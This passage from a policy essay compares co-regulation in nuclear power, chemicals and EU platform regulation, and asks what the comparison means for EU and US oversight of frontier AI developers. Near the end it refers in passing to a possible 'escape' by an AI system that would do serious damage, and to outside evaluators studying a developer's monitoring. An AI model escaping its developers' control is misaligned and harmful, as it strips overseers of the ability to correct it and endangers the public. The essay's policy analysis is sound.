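Illinois could fix this cheaply because few companies are large enough for the law to cover. Each year its emergency management agency could choose one or two audits at random and have independent specialists repeat part of the work with full access. The agency can already charge developers for the cost of administering the law. Its first annual report on frontier AI safety, due by January 2029, may also recommend changes to the law, including a right to see the full audit file.

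## When co-regulation works: evidence from other industries

American nuclear power companies have inspected one another's plants since 1980, with far better results than Boeing got from its in-house inspectors. American chemical companies tried a less strict version of the same idea, with little benefit. Researchers have studied both schemes closely, along with polluters who promised the US government that they would police themselves. The EU also has several years' experience with a voluntary code on disinformation. None of these cases is a controlled experiment, but together they give a fair idea of what co-regulation needs to work.

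### Nuclear operators that inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that meeting the government's requirements wasn't enough, and urged the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". By December the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to do this.

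INPO sends teams, which include staff from other utilities, to examine each plant's equipment, procedures, workers and managers. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) that visits took place about every 17 months. INPO briefs the company's chief executive on the results in front of the company's managers. At an annual meeting, INPO's president also showed all the chief executives how their plants ranked. One chief executive called this "management by embarrassment" in an interview for the best-known account of INPO, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which draws on well over a hundred interviews. The title comes from another chief executive, who said each operator was a hostage of all the others. An accident at one plant could turn the public against all nuclear plants, and electricity can come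 from other sources.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can't legally close a plant. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, retell Rees's main example of how it gets plants to improve without that power. Reviewers found that managers at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant weren't enforcing standards, and a year later they again found serious problems. INPO's president wrote the company's chief executive a stern letter and met him privately. When another review found a long list of faults, INPO convened an industry panel. The panel's harsh criticism led the company's board to push the top managers into early retirement, and their successors made the changes.

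The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had a large part in this. It had ordered Peach Bottom to shut down in March 1987, after learning that operators slept on duty, and the managers left the following year. The company was losing money on the closed plant, so it had good reason to listen to INPO.

Taylor and Wolak report that American nuclear plants produced less than half of their potential output in the early 1970s and almost 91 percent in 2010. The risk of an unplanned shutdown fell after Three Mile Island, and it fell most at the plants where it had been highest.

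It is hard to tell how much of this was due to INPO. Taylor and Wolak also credit tighter government oversight, shared technical research, mergers that put more plants under experienced operators, and new pricing rules that rewarded reliable output. Every nuclear utility belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare with. The reviews also did not prevent every serious problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had built up over several years, during which both INPO and the NRC had visited the plant.

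INPO is also secretive. It originally sent its evaluations to the whole industry, but reviewers softened their language to avoid embarrassing the chief executives who funded them. INPO then restricted each evaluation to the plant's owner, and its former head, James Ellis, told a government inquiry cited by Taylor and Wolak that discussions became more candid. But the secrecy left the public less informed. GAO found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC had decided not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry in private.

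GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, although in 1982 the NRC had cut back one type of special inspection because INPO was doing similar work. The balance between NRC inspection and industry self-regulation may now be shifting. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that the NRC plans to reduce inspections, and that its chair justifies this partly by the industry's own safety culture. Yet only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors has joined INPO's scheme for suppliers, and many of the others are start-ups that have never been through an industry-wide crisis. Ellis himself concluded in a presentation on INPO's record that self-regulation is "not perfect and not sufficient".

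### A chemical code without penalties

The chemical industry had a similar motive to reform. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and by 1990 only 14 percent of Americans viewed the industry favourably, down from 30 percent a decade earlier. Nash compared trade associations' environmental codes and found that these codes appear in industries the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy.

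In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association made its own code, Responsible Care, a condition of membership. The code contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. For example, companies had to pursue "ongoing reduction" of waste, which they could have done by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but one of its board members described the approach as a velvet glove with no iron fist, and by the late 1990s the association had not expelled any company.

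King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, cut pollution faster than other chemical companies. They could compare the two groups because US law requires plants to report their toxic emissions to a public register, whether or not their owners are members. The data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996.

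Some chemicals are far more harmful per pound than others, so King and Lenox weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity. They divided the pounds emitted of each chemical by the smallest spill, in pounds, that a company must report to the authorities. That threshold is one pound for the most toxic substances and 5,000 pounds for mild ones such as isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of the most toxic substances counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit each year, and scored each plant by the difference between its actual and expected emissions.

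Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join Responsible Care, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox adjusted for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but that test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period. So the evidence that Responsible Care didn't speed up improvement is stronger than the evidence that the program slowed it down.

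The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in these years. Non-members began cutting theirs faster after 1990, while members continued at their earlier pace. One possible explanation is that the code drew campaigners' attention to the companies that hadn't joined.

The study has limits. King and Lenox measured emissions but not accidents or worker safety, which the code also covered. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms did, which would make them look dirtier than they were. The statistical models also explained only a small part of the variation between firms.

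The results fit a familiar problem. Companies that join such a scheme share in the industry's better reputation whether or not they make an effort, and the worst performers gain most from being grouped with better ones. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) analyses this as a combination of free riding, bad firms joining to hide among good ones, and members making less effort after they join. *Policing Pollution* (Gunningham, 1994), a study for an Australian research council, had already identified collective-action problems in the scheme.

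The association consulted outsiders through a public advisory panel until it abolished the panel in 2000, according to a member who served on it for seven years. Writing in *Environmental Ethics*, he concluded that self-regulation could bring partial benefits but couldn't replace government rules. In the years after 2000, the association made outside certification compulsory, which addressed one of the weaknesses King and Lenox had found.

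### When firms keep their promises

A company that promises to police itself may change its behaviour or only its image. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied what determines whether behaviour changes, using data on US industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. The Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. Short and Toffel treated use of this policy as a commitment to self-regulate, and examined which sites then complied better with the law.

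Sites were more likely to follow through on their commitments if regulators closely monitored them and their competitors. They were less likely to follow through if they had committed under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor compliance record. Ruvinsky's summary in *Virtue or Else* is that regulators' monitoring mattered more than their threats.

The finding about threats complicates the usual advice that governments should threaten an industry with regulation until it reforms itself. The two can be reconciled, because a general expectation of inspections differs from a threat aimed at one firm already in trouble, which may promise whatever ends the pressure. Still, a regulator that bullies a reluctant company into signing a code shouldn't expect the company's behavior to change much.

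The finding about poor compliers is also a warning, because they are the companies that most need to change. INPO seems to have done better with weak plants, perhaps because it kept sending inspectors back and because a failure at one plant would have hurt the other operators too. Short and Toffel didn't assign sites at random to close or light surveillance, so other differences between the sites may explain part of what they found.

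### An EU code that became part of a law

The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation is the closest parallel to the AI Code. The first version, which Facebook, Google, Twitter and others signed in October 2018, had no legal backing. An advisory group of media organisations, researchers and consumer representatives had already dismissed the text because it contained no measurable objectives or means of enforcement.

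The Commission's own evaluation in September 2020 largely confirmed this criticism. It found that platforms applied the code unevenly across countries and used different definitions, and that it was hard to judge whether anything was working without shared indicators. National media regulators complained that they couldn't verify what the platforms told them.

A stronger version followed in June 2022, with 34 signatories, 44 commitments and 128 measures. Signatories now had to report regularly, with figures for each country. By then the EU had agreed on the text of the Digital Services Act (DSA), which obliges very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks and allows fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. In February 2025 the Commission and the board of national regulators accepted the code as a code of conduct under the DSA, with effect from 1 July. Independent auditors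 must now check every year whether the large platforms keep their commitments under the code.

Making the promises enforceable led companies to promise less. Twitter, now X, left the code in May 2023, three months before its duties under the DSA began. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that it wouldn't build fact-checks into search results or YouTube's rankings. The campaign group Democracy Reporting International counted 31 percent fewer sign-ups to the code's measures by the large platforms and search engines than in 2022. Companies could stay in the code and drop the commitments they disliked.

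After X left the code, the Commission could still fine it for a misleading verification badge, a poor advertising archive and obstacles for researchers who wanted data, because the DSA regulates all three whether or not a platform signs a code. The law gave much less support to fact-checking, so platforms could abandon it with less legal risk.

There is little evidence on whether the code reduced disinformation. In a 2023 pilot in Poland, Slovakia and Spain, the company TrustLab found misleading posts easiest to discover on X and hardest on YouTube. But X may have differed from YouTube even before X left the code, and nobody had comparable measurements from 2018.

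### Six conditions

In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Co-Regulation* (2009), the historian Edward Balleisen and the political scientist Marc Eisner proposed that how well co-regulation works depends on five factors. These are how much firms care about their reputation, whether the subject benefits from flexibility in the details of the rules, whether the private regulators have enough capacity and independence, how transparent the process is, and how seriously the government holds those regulators to account.

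The four cases support most of this and add two points. Duties have to be measurable, and those in the chemical code and the first disinformation code were not. Reputational pressure also works better when one firm's failure hurts all the others. The combined list has six conditions.

| Condition | Evidence for it | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| A credible threat of direct regulation | The NRC could close plants while INPO pressed them to improve | Sites that made promises under an explicit threat kept them less often |
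| Measurable duties | Responsible Care and the 2018 disinformation code had no shared measures of success | Firms may neglect whatever nobody measures |
| A regulator able to check | Close surveillance made US industrial sites more likely to keep their promises | A private body can do much of the checking if someone checks it |
| Sanctions | Responsible Care expelled nobody, and its members did no better than others | INPO relies on embarrassment and on pressure through company boards |
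| Openness to outsiders | Public emissions data exposed Responsible Care's weak results | INPO's reviews became franker in private |
| Firms that suffer from each other's failures | Three Mile Island threatened every nuclear operator | Bhopal damaged the whole chemical industry, but many firms still made little effort |

The last complication matters a lot for AI. Chemical companies shared a bad reputation, but they could repair it with advertising as well as with cleaner plants. They were also much more numerous than nuclear utilities and competed with each other, whereas most nuclear utilities had regional monopolies.

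Mascini reviewed the literature on private parties in regulation and concluded that self-regulation by manufacturers works better in small groups of similar manufacturers with an obvious interest in solving the problem. He also found that it works better when its goals are modest, but that it then achieves less. High compliance with a code may therefore show only that its requirements were easy to meet.

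These conditions come from a handful of well-known cases, none of which isolates the effect of a single condition. INPO met nearly all six, so we can't tell from its success which were essential. It succeeded despite its secrecy, so an industry can do well without much openness, at least while a public regulator has full access.

### How frontier AI compares

The table applies the list to the EU's arrangements as they stood in early December 2026, with some evidence from the United States.

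| Condition | For | Against | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible threat | The AI Act's duties bind every provider, and the Commission can impose common rules if the Code fails | It can't impose them while the Code is adequate; the White House accord has no law behind it | Mixed |
| Measurable duties | The Code has exact deadlines for incidents and requires measurable risk tiers | Each company sets its own tiers, and the Code has no performance indicators | Partly met |
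| Ability to check | The Commission can demand documents and test models | The AI Office's safety unit is small, and US export controls have delayed testing | Weak |
| Sanctions | Fines can reach 3 percent of turnover, and the Commission can restrict a model | It had announced neither against a model provider after four months | Untested |
| Openness | Outside evaluators can publish findings, and staff can report breaches | The full Model Reports go to the AI Office, so outsiders can't compare them | Weak |
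| Shared damage | After the Hugging Face break-in, governments called for mandatory testing of all frontier developers | Developers compete for customers and may gain from a rival's accident | Mixed |

The EU's AI Code is in a better position than Responsible Care was, because it explains duties that already bind every provider and carry fines. It most resembles the disinformation code after 2022, except that no independent auditor checks each year whether its signatories keep their commitments. The White House accord, which carries no penalties, is closer to Responsible Care.

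The largest gap is in checking. According to Taylor and Wolak, the NRC had about 4,000 staff when the United States had roughly 100 reactors. That is about 40 per reactor, although many worked on other matters, such as waste and medical uses of radiation. The AI Office's safety unit has about 40 people for all providers of models with systemic risk.

### Why the conditions may be out of reach

Reviewers from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) could return to the same plants for decades. By 2010 they had carried out more than 1,200 reviews, an average of over 16 per plant, and no American company had completed a new reactor since 1996. They knew what a well-run plant looked like and could tell whether a plant had improved since its last review. Frontier developers, by contrast, replace their main models within months. At INPO's old interval of 17 months, a company could release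 and retire a model between two visits.

Utilities could also share expertise more easily than AI companies can, because an engineer from one utility could inspect another's control room without taking away its customers. If Anthropic's engineers inspected OpenAI's training methods, they would learn things that were very valuable to their own company. Few evaluators are free of this conflict, and AI companies compete to hire them. Competition law may also prevent companies from punishing each other for breaking a shared code, a problem that King and Lenox noted in the chemical industry.

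Competition also makes restraint expensive. Taylor and Wolak worried about this even in nuclear power, where more plants now sell electricity at market prices. A plant spends about $15 to produce a megawatt-hour. At a typical price of $55, a 1,000-megawatt plant earns $40,000 an hour above that cost. At the $3,000 that Texas prices reached in the summer of 2011, it earns almost $3 million. A manager who has doubts about a valve would then give up about 75 times as much by shutting down for an hour. AI developers face a similar temptation in the weeks after finishing a model that beats every competitor's, and this happens more often than price spikes like the one in Texas.

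The political threat behind the rules is also weaker. The NRC regulated American utilities that couldn't move their plants, whereas the Commission mostly regulates foreign companies whose government has threatened consequences over earlier fines. If developers expect the Commission to back down, its power to restrict a model won't influence them much. Short and Toffel's results suggest that the companies with the worst records, which a code most needs to reach, would be the least likely to change after signing one.

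### Why they may still be within reach

With so few developers, frontier AI has one large advantage over the chemical industry. King and Lenox drew on a long-standing argument in economics that cooperation is easier in small groups, where one or two members may gain enough from a shared benefit to bear most of the burden of providing it. A company that could go unnoticed among the 160 members of a trade association would stand out among a dozen model providers. Even a regulator with a small staff can know each provider well.

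Developers have begun to behave as if they share a reputation. Competitors signed the White House accord and the Paris declaration together, and OpenAI has let outside evaluators study its monitoring and training. If another escape did serious damage, governments would be unlikely to restrict only the company responsible. The comparison with nuclear power is imperfect because a country can replace a reactor with a gas plant but may feel it can't do without AI. Taylor and Wolak think a similar belief protected banks from the full consequences of the 2008 crisis. As the economy comes to depend more on frontier models, it becomes less plausible that an accident would close the industry, so developers have less incentive to protect their shared reputation.

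Some developers have also asked for rules. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to the US Senate that an agency license the most capable models, and in 2025 Anthropic endorsed California's frontier safety law. Such support is useful but unreliable. In May 2025, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Companies may want rules that bind their competitors, or mild national rules that replace stricter state ones, so their support for a particular bill is better evidence of what they will accept than their support for regulation in general.

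Officials could also decide to fix most of the weak points in the table. The Commission could publish comparable figures on incidents and late reports, require a yearly audit as the DSA does, and hire more people. None of this depends on a breakthrough in AI safety, though the audit might need a change in the law. The pessimistic case is stronger on the pace of change, the rivalry between developers and the attitude of the US government, which officials can't control.

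INPO also took time to become effective. Some members resisted it during its first five years, according to slides published by CSIS, and the changes at Peach Bottom came more than eight years after it was founded. A few months without a fine therefore don't show that the EU's system has failed. But the AI Office will have to learn its job while the models change, whereas nuclear operators ran much the same reactors throughout those eight years.
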